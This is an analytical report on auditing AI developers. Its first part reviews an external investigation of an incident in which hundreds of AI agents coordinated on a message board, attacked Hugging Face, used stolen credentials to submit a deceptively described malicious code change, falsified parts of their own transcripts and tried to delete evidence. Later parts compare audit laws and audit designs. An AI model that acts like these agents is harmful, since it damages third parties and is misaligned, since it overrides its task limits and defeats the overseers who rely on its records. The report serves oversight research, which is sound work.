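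The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It is a fair question, since 30 to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, but the answer could also shift some blame away from the model. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

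About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not question the research model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

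OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a general description of the scope and terms. The private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they had marked.

### Two ways of choosing transcripts

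A transcript records the actions and reasoning of one agent. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set, for a total of about 285. It found the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. OpenAI also provided a full copy of the message board, but only late on the last day of the first visit.

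This search selected agents that had behaved badly, so it didn't favour OpenAI. But like the flagged logs in the earlier sampling example, the transcripts it found couldn't show how common the bad behaviour was. The search was also likely to miss agents that helped prepare the attack without mentioning Hugging Face, and agents that saw the plan and didn't take part.

In their first draft, on 1 August, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. Two days later they asked for a broader set of records, but said they would carry on without it if they could describe the gap clearly. OpenAI chose to carry on without it, because collecting everything would take a long time.

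During the second visit, the investigators checked for gaps in their transcripts by drawing 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those among their transcripts. (OpenAI later found six.) Their next draft said that they could be missing important events. OpenAI then ran its own check, starting from 2,000 random messages, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It invited the investigators back to look at a more complete set.

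OpenAI didn't have to do this, and it deserves some credit for confirming an embarrassing result. But the investigators' freedom to describe the gap in public probably helped, because a developer has more reason to fill a gap in the evidence if the published report will otherwise mention it.

On the third visit the investigators received 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI had selected every transcript of the two models on the hacking test from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. Unlike the search for signs of a break-in, this search didn't depend on what an agent did after it found the board. It was also simple enough for an outsider to understand and test. The investigators now had about 1,300 different transcripts, including the original 285. That total implies that the new search left out around 100 of the 285, so it didn't fully replace the old one.

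### What the larger set changed

After two visits, the investigators knew what kinds of messages the agents sent but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They had even mistaken "PHASEONE," a name that appeared all over the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it referred to an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

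With transcripts from nearly every agent on the board, the investigators could see which agent had written a message, which agents had read it and what they did next. They could then reconstruct projects that ran for days and involved hundreds of agents. Some agents had risked failing their own task to get information for the others. The attack on Hugging Face came out of the agents' work on these projects.

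They could also calculate rates. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. They could not have calculated this rate from the original 285 transcripts, because OpenAI had selected those for signs of the attack.

On the third visit, the investigators also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. If the rate was similar in the original 285, about 20 of those would also have contained falsified passages. The investigators' first search for deception had missed such cases, so they may have found them more because of extra time and a better search than because of extra files. Since each visit added time as well as files, it is impossible to say exactly how much the choice of transcripts had distorted the earlier drafts.

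Some published findings are still based on the narrower set. For example, the investigators looked at only 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended, and they did not have time to redo all of this work.

### What 100 messages can show

The investigators repeated their completeness check on the larger set. They drew 100 random messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files, and had an AI model search the transcripts for the point at which an agent wrote each one. It found that point for 93 messages. For six more it identified a likely author but not the exact point, and for one it found no author. (The categories in the published table add up to 101, so one of the counts is slightly wrong, but this hardly matters.)

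METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that the dataset contains a bit over 90% of that activity. The second figure is lower because many transcripts end early or are missing a section due to a restart of the agent's working environment.

| Transcripts checked | Messages in sample | Traced | 95% range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
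| About 285, investigators' check | 15 about the attack | 3 | 4% to 48% |
| About 285, OpenAI's check | About 300 about the attack | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300, author identified | 100 of any kind | 99 | 95% to nearly 100% |
| About 1,300, exact point found | 100 of any kind | 93 | 86% to 97% |

A sample of 100 is large enough to show that the new set was far more complete than the old one. If agents in the new set had written only 90% of the messages, the chance of identifying who wrote at least 99 of the 100 sampled messages would be about 0.03%. The sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%", because a true share of exactly 95% would produce a result this good about 4% of the time.

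The sample provides much less evidence about any particular agent. The board held roughly 63,000 messages other than files, or about 50 per agent. If the transcript of an agent with 50 messages were missing, the sample would have had only about an 8% chance of including any of them. The check also gives every message the same weight, so if ten messages had been crucial to the attack, the sample would have had less than a 2% chance of including at least one.

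No sample from the board, however large, could reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting, or a message deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that hosted the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. They think it unlikely that the agents changed the copy much, but they can't rule it out.

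Both sets of records came from OpenAI. An auditor who wanted a more independent check could start with records from the victim, Hugging Face. It counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Tracing a random 100 of those actions back to transcripts would also test for attackers that never used the board.

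### The remaining limits

Agents also communicated in places the copy of the board didn't cover, including services outside OpenAI. The investigators think these places carried a small minority of the relevant messages. The record before July is much thinner. OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July, which erased the messages on an earlier board, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the preceding ten days.

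The falsified passages are a more unusual problem, because the agents under investigation had tampered with the evidence. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but a good enough forgery might be impossible to detect from the transcript.

The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the actual time, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

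The biggest limit was how much people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them and pick out important passages for a person to check. The investigators also read some passages at random, but the model had selected most of what they saw.

GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis wasn't reliable. One copy overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description. The copy that summarised this didn't make the deception clear, and a copy asked to review the summary suggested it might have been too harsh. The model had also taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed if it had. Still, three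 people could not have studied this much material in six days without AI help.

### Was the investigation independent?

Online commenters on the report praised the investigators and criticised OpenAI's terms. Some said that nobody should call the work independent when OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite the investigators back. One wanted the sort of access that American investigators get after a plane crash, required by law if companies refuse. Another argued that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn if OpenAI would not let them study how the agents' cooperation began. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the incident, and cite its terms as a sign that auditors' authority remains unsettled even after a serious incident.

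The investigators were much more positive. They called OpenAI very forthcoming, pointed to the extra data and return visits, and said the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". But they acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that this worry affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to comments from OpenAI.

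The critics are right that OpenAI had control. It chose the dates, supplied all the main records and made the final decision on what non-public information the report could include. But if the investigators had quit, the public would have had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts, and probably nobody outside OpenAI would have known that the first batch of transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity.

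The terms matter most for the reassuring findings. It is hard to see how friendlier terms could have created the evidence that hundreds of agents attacked another company. The finding that agents very rarely thought about hiding from humans is much less certain, because it depends on the transcripts being complete and on GPT-5.6 Sol detecting deception in them. The investigators say their searches can't rule out more serious examples.

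### What METR wants next time

In late July, before the investigation started, METR published proposals for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to systematically track incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also test what happens when developers leave parts of that data out of training.

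At OpenAI, the investigators eventually got nearly complete transcripts for one week, along with the interviews. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model behind most of the attack, and the agreement ruled out questions about training. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was a narrower one, and its findings can't establish whether the next model will behave the same way.

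## What do laws and standards let auditors demand?

The investigators at OpenAI could ask for transcripts, but they had no legal power to make the company provide them. A law can create that power by requiring developers to hire private auditors and open their files to them, or by letting a public authority demand the files. A company usually knows when an auditor it has hired is coming, so a legal right to arrive unannounced tends to belong to public authorities.

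Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. California passed two laws in September that regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

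The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers and evaluate their models. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines by private firms, and also lets the Commission inspect them itself.

The table compares these laws and ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general international standard for bodies that certify companies' management systems. "No rule" means the text doesn't deal with the question.

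| Law or standard | Must the company get notice? | Who chooses the records? | How long does the audit last? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No rule | No rule on selection; the auditor gets what is "reasonably necessary" | No rule, but one audit a year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for not having the audit done; no separate penalty for withholding records |
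| California AB 1405 | No rule | No rule | No rule | The auditor must report material gaps; no penalty for the developer |
| California SB 813 | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule; audits are voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit duty | No audit duty | No audit duty | No audit duty |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Yes, in effect: a request with a deadline | The Commission decides what to request | The Commission sets the deadline for access; no fixed length for the evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
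| EU DSA, yearly audits | No rule | The auditor | No fixed length, but at least one audit a year | The auditor must explain the gap; the Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of turnover |
| EU DSA, Commission inspections | No duty to warn the platform | The Commission | No fixed length | Up to 1% of turnover |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Usually; exceptions for complaints, changes and suspended certificates | The auditor | The certifier works out the time for each client | The certifier suspends the certificate |

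### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with these and related duties, and assesses its internal controls. If a developer's framework promised a safety sign-off for every release, the auditor would have to find out whether the sign-offs took place.

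The Act requires an audit every year but doesn't specify which months it must cover, so an auditor who looked only at November might satisfy the Act. The developer will also know roughly when to expect the auditor, because it has to sign a contract first. The Act doesn't stop them from agreeing that the auditor will choose the month, or the files, on arrival. But the developer would have to accept those terms, and it could look for an auditor who asked for less.

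The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This is much better than depending on an invitation. But the Act doesn't settle who decides what is necessary. The compliance officer in the sign-off example could honestly have believed that her export was all the auditor needed.

The developer can also restrict note-taking and copying, and can insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. These precautions make sense for model weights or security plans. If the developer applied them to everything, they would badly hamper a completeness check, since nobody can match a list of 100,000 tasks against billing records from memory. The auditor could run the comparison on one of the developer's computers, but would then have to trust that computer.

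Auditing standards may fill some of the gaps. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and financial auditing standards already let the auditor choose the sample. But the Act names no particular standard, and it isn't obvious which ones are generally accepted for audits of AI developers, so a developer that disliked random sampling could argue that the financial standards don't apply.

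The report must describe the auditor's method and the kind of information reviewed, so readers should at least be able to learn how the auditor worked. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also send a redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

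The penalty is the weakest part of the Illinois law. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. A first fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that must be audited. The law lists failing to have an audit done as a violation, but not withholding files from the auditor. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the required access doesn't satisfy the law. That argument seems strong if the developer showed the auditor almost nothing, but much weaker if it left out one log.

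A bad finding could also lead to a fine, since a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. In the twelve-month model described earlier, a surprise check of one month deters violations only if the penalty is at least 12 times the monthly cost of complying. A $1 million fine would therefore be enough only for procedures that cost less than about $83,000 a month, which would pay for only a few engineers. Harm to the developer's reputation could matter more than the fine, but that depends on how much of the report is left after redaction.

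The Act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor among those recipients. Staff who point an auditor to a missing file may still have protection, since the Act also amends Illinois's general whistleblower law, but legislators could easily have added an explicit right to speak to the auditor. The two former OpenAI employees who believed they had lost their jobs over contact with outside evaluators show why staff might want that right.

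### California and New York

California's AB 1405 deals with missing evidence more directly. From 2029, anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with the state's AI laws must register with a state agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". The auditor who ran out of time after reading 40 chatbot files would have had to report that they hadn't assessed the other 60 releases. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so somebody could check the results later.

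However, the auditor must give this report only to the company it audited, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The law also doesn't tell the auditor to draw an adverse inference from a refusal to provide files. Its main sanction is that auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, and it sets no penalty for a developer that withholds files. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own professional standards instead, if their reports cover the same subjects.

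The second Californian law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, a smaller group of auditors that the state will recognise as expert. The state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for choosing them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a clause that rules out requiring anyone to hire one of these organisations, or to undergo any audit, as a condition of developing or running an AI system.

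A developer might still want an audit in case somebody sues it, because SB 813 makes a properly conducted audit relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm. One earlier version of the bill would have given developers a defence against liability if an approved body had certified the system, and another would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Either would have made a favourable result far more valuable, and organisations seem to prepare most when they have a lot to gain. So the final version is probably better for audit validity, although it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

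New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require audits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. This would show whether anyone independent took part, but not necessarily what they were able to see. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York may eventually ask for more detail.

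(DLA Piper calls the Illinois Act the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. This is true of state laws on frontier developers, but New York City's Local Law 144 already required audits of hiring tools.)

### Federal proposals

No federal law requires third-party audits of AI developers. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire verification organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is also a proposal, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. None of the three currently gives auditors a right to any documents.

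A developer may comply with a federal regime instead of the Illinois audit requirement if Illinois has approved that regime. Illinois may approve a regime only if it requires independent audits under rules at least substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois Act. The Act has no rules on notice or sampling, so a federal regime could leave both to the developer and still qualify.

### The European Commission's powers over AI models

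The AI Act gives a public authority the job that Illinois gives to a hired auditor. Under Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents the law requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether it is complying. (A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, like the models behind chatbots.) Before the Commission asks, the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. This could help the officials ask better questions, but it could also show the provider what interests them.

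The Commission decides what to request, but the provider's staff find the files. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently ignores a request or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Because the rule covers negligence, it could in principle apply to a careless keyword search that missed half the files recording breaches. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

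The Commission would first have to discover the omission and then word its request carefully. If officials asked the developer in the sign-off example for all its sign-off forms, 70 forms would be a complete and truthful answer. They would learn about the other 30 releases only by asking for a list of everything the company had released.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU (RGPD, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*). In the first case, the provider will already have answered questions about its documents, so the evaluation is unlikely to surprise it. The request for access must also state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline (Blue Note Logic, *Power to conduct evaluations*), so the provider learns the topic and the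 approximate date.

Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, and the Commission made its first requests that month. The procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July give it broad access, which makes up for some of the surprise lost through advance notice. Under these rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for source code, model weights, the systems that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation.

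The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, if necessary to protect the evaluation. None of the American laws gives a private auditor a similar right to work unobserved.

A provider could still change its system between the request and the test. The Commission's decision must specify the components and conditions of access, so officials could ask for a record of the earlier settings, but the procedural rules don't require them to ask for one.

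The Commission picks the experts who carry out an evaluation for it, and it can choose from a standing list without a new selection procedure. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. The provider may object that an expert isn't independent or qualified. When judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it may count against the people who know developers' systems best, because most of them gained that knowledge under contract.

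The Commission may reopen a case it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, such as when a provider escaped a fine by withholding evidence. If the danger is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law. Providers also have safeguards, including at least 21 days to respond in writing to preliminary findings that could lead to a fine.

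### Audits and inspections under the Digital Services Act

The DSA has more detailed rules on private audits than any of the AI laws. These rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the audits cover duties such as assessing the service's risks and handling illegal content. Google and Meta run such services and also develop AI, but a DSA audit of a platform isn't an audit of how the company builds its models.

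Under Article 37, the platform must undergo an audit at least once a year by an independent auditor that it chooses and pays. It must give the auditor "access to all relevant data and premises", answer questions, and not hamper or unduly influence the work. If the auditor can't examine something, the report has to explain why. The auditor can't punish a platform that refuses to cooperate, but the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

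The Commission added detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. The auditor chooses the sample size and sampling method, and the sample must be representative. The auditor must also consider changes to the service during the audited period and how its algorithms personalise what people see. An auditor who followed these rules could hardly rely on one well-prepared month or on the product with the best-kept records, but the rules would help less with the 30 releases that never entered the sign-off tool.

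Neither Article 37 nor the sampling rules give the private auditor a right to arrive unannounced. The Commission, however, can inspect a platform's premises under Article 69, and its officials may examine and copy records there and demand explanations of how the algorithms work. The Commission has to inform the national regulator beforehand, but the article doesn't require it to warn the platform. A platform that refuses an inspection risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover.

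Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give the Commission no equivalent right to enter a developer's offices. This hardly matters for testing a model, since evaluators can work remotely. It matters more for checking whether staff follow the safety rules, because the Commission has to ask for the files and wait for the developer to send them.

### Certification standards

A developer can also ask a private body to certify that its system for managing AI meets an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certifiers and builds on the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under those rules, the certifier and the company agree on the dates of the audit in advance. The company has to give the auditors access to the relevant records, areas and staff, and the auditors gather their evidence by "appropriate sampling". So the auditors choose the records, with wide discretion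 over what counts as "appropriate".

ISO/IEC 17021-1 provides for short-notice or unannounced visits when a certifier needs to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up on a suspended certificate. The certifier must tell clients in advance under what conditions such visits can happen, and must take extra care in choosing the team because the company has no chance to object to its members. A private contract can allow surprise visits because the company agrees to the possibility long before anyone picks a date.

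A company that refuses the regular audits loses the use of its certificate, at least temporarily. This requires no court or fine, but it hurts the company only if customers or regulators care about the certificate. The grounds for a surprise visit are also narrow. A certifier that waits for a complaint or a known change will seldom make a surprise visit to a developer whose problems no outsider has noticed.

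## Which audit designs reduce these effects, and what do they cost?

A developer and an auditor can agree on stricter terms than any law requires. The table rates five audit designs. The ratings are judgements based on evidence from AI and other fields, because nobody has compared the designs in practice at an AI developer.

| Design | Temporary preparation | Selected records | Too little time | What it leaves open | Main cost |
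|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled audit, auditor draws the records | Helps for past conduct only | Helps a lot | No help | Conduct that leaves no record | Extra weeks of auditors' work |
| Scheduled audit with a surprise follow-up | Exposes changes the developer later drops | Helps only if the auditor draws the records | A little help | What happened before the notice | A few days' work and some disruption |
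| Standing access with short-notice requests | Helps a lot for records | Helps a lot if auditors can search for themselves | Some help | Systems outside the access | Vetting, security and the risk of leaks |
| Embedded evaluators | Probably helps a lot | Helps a lot if they can search for themselves | Helps most | Whether the evaluators stay independent | Years of salaries and the risk of leaks |
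| Continuous monitoring | Helps a lot for whatever it covers | Helps only for connected systems | Helps with measuring, less with judging | Anything outside the monitoring | Building and running the software |

Having auditors draw the records at random is cheap enough to belong in every audit. It can worsen a shortage of time, though, because 20 random files take longer to find than 20 that a compliance officer has ready.

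An unannounced follow-up in the spring would have helped the auditor who saw eight sign-offs for eight releases in November, because the two borrowed reviewers would have been back in their old jobs and some releases would have had no sign-off. If the developer knows that a follow-up could come at any time in the next six months, it has to keep the reviewers for that whole time to be sure of passing, and by then it has done much of the work that the policy requires.

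Developers object that surprise visits are disruptive. The contract can limit the disruption, for example by allowing the auditor half a day of staff time per visit and forbidding any interruption of a training run. Those limits would rule out some model tests but would leave plenty of time to collect 30 release files.

### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

The best experiment on audit design comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports.

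Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They studied 473 plants and randomly placed about half in the new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
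- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched those of the colleges.

Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably reporting readings they had not taken.

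Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% exceeded it in surprise measurements. Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings were within the limits 29 percentage points more often than the surprise measurements. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported violations more often under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms.

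About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old one (95% range roughly 0.02 to 0.41). The drop came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues note that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Capping a few very high readings in the old system reduces the estimated drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

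They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

The experiment didn't test advance notice, because plants in both systems knew when the auditor would come. But most of the original gap between scheduled audits and surprise visits disappeared under the new system, even though its audits were still scheduled, so advance notice can't have been the main cause. Scheduled audits under the new system still found readings within the limits about 5 percentage points more often than surprise visits did, which could reflect preparation, some continued false reporting or chance.

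### Which parts would work for AI audits?

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time.

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues discuss a levy on the industry, a pool that a regulator administers, and payment by insurers, but don't choose between them. Under central payment, evaluators would still depend on developers for access, so they would also need a right of access that doesn't rest on the developer's goodwill.

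Random assignment of auditors is harder because few organisations can audit an AI developer, and some cover only one subject, as SecureBio does with biology. Gujarat, by contrast, had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three are qualified to audit AI developers, each developer will soon know all of them. An auditor may also need months to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors have a lot to learn about each client. One option is to assign a main auditor for three years and have a second auditor reread randomly chosen files.

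Back-checks, the colleges' repeat visits, could work even better in AI audits. A plant's pollution changes between visits, so two honest readings can differ, whereas two auditors who read the same incident file are looking at the same evidence. A small second firm could reread 20 files in a few days.

Paying auditors for accuracy makes less sense, because whether an incident was serious is partly a matter of judgement. Auditors who are paid for matching a second auditor's opinion may just learn to guess it.

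Even if auditors reported more honestly, developers might also not change their behavior much. Gujarat's dirtiest plants faced closure, while the fines in Illinois are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue.

### Access without an appointment

An auditor with standing access can ask in the morning for 20 files by the end of the day. A manager could tidy a few of them in that time but couldn't rework a whole year's records in case the auditor picked the bad ones.

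The main objection is that auditors might leak secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing two methods from company mergers. "Clean rooms" are isolated workspaces for sensitive material, and "clean teams" are people who see the material but stay out of any decision where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. They also suggest dividing the secrets among several auditors. That would make completeness checks harder, since an auditor who sees only the release list can't compare it with a server log that only another auditor may open. The developer could solve this by giving one auditor versions of both records containing only release numbers and dates.

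Secrecy is a good reason to limit what auditors see but not to give developers long notice, because a file is just as sensitive when the auditor asks for it a month in advance.

Developers may also refuse to take part if an auditor insists on surprise. Evaluators could reduce this risk by agreeing on common terms, so that a developer can't choose a more lenient evaluator. If a developer still refuses, a scheduled audit with a narrower finding is usually better than no audit, because it can still reveal problems.

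Embedded evaluators have time to find out where the awkward files are. They may also befriend staff, start to see problems as the company does, and hesitate to write something that would embarrass their friends. The usual remedies include rotation and a waiting period before anyone moves between auditor and developer. Rotation is probably not enough, since auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite a three-year limit. It would help to have another organisation redo a random part of the embedded team's work, using files it draws itself.

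### Continuous monitoring and hardware attestation

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year and look at releases and training runs as they happen. They would use software to monitor filter settings and model behaviour continuously, so a developer couldn't prepare for a particular day.

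Monitoring software covers only the systems connected to it, so an auditor's monitor could have the same kind of gap as the one METR found in Anthropic's. Someone also has to investigate the alerts. If the software raises 40 a week and each takes an hour, that is full-time work for one person.

Continuous monitoring has to send data out of the developer's systems without letting attackers in. One possibility is a data diode, a device that passes information in only one direction, so nobody could use it to send commands back to the servers. The developer and auditor could agree in advance on a few measurements for it to send out.

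Hardware attestation checks what a server is running. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the server starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with that key. The auditor uses the manufacturer's public key to verify the signature, then compares the hash with the hash of the version they tested. If the two match, that server loaded the same version.

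The developer could still run a different version on other servers, so the auditor also needs an account of all the developer's computing. A tampered chip could sign a false statement, so Brundage and colleagues include testing samples of the hardware to destruction. Attestation can't show whether a person read a safety form before signing it. Brundage and colleagues report early trials of related technology with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production.

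### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine many of these methods in their four AI Assurance Levels. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with some filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
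| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Some model internals; samples of logs; information on past incidents; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; hidden systems | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, and any system, process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
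| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of sites and chips, and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 looks very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. (They think serious investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027.)

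AAL-2 auditors rely on their samples being representative and on the company not actively deceiving them, so they could miss the 30 unsigned releases in the sign-off example. Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-2 finding that is suitably narrow, since it confirms that the company followed its release procedure "for this deployment".

Brundage and colleagues reserve short-notice and unannounced inspections for AAL-4, but honest companies also tidy up before visits and hand over the records that are easiest to find. Missing sign-offs are the sort of sloppiness AAL-2 should detect.

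Auditors could make short-notice requests for records at AAL-2. At that level they already work with the company for months, read samples of its logs and interview its staff, so most of the vetting and security work is done. Choosing 20 files without warning would add only a few days. If auditors drew the files at random from a checked list, they would also no longer have to assume that the files were representative. Surprise inspections of data centres could reasonably wait until later, because they involve physical security and might interrupt valuable work.

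Even with these additions, a company that forged its logs as it went along could still pass an AAL-2 audit.

### Refusals, reports and protection for staff

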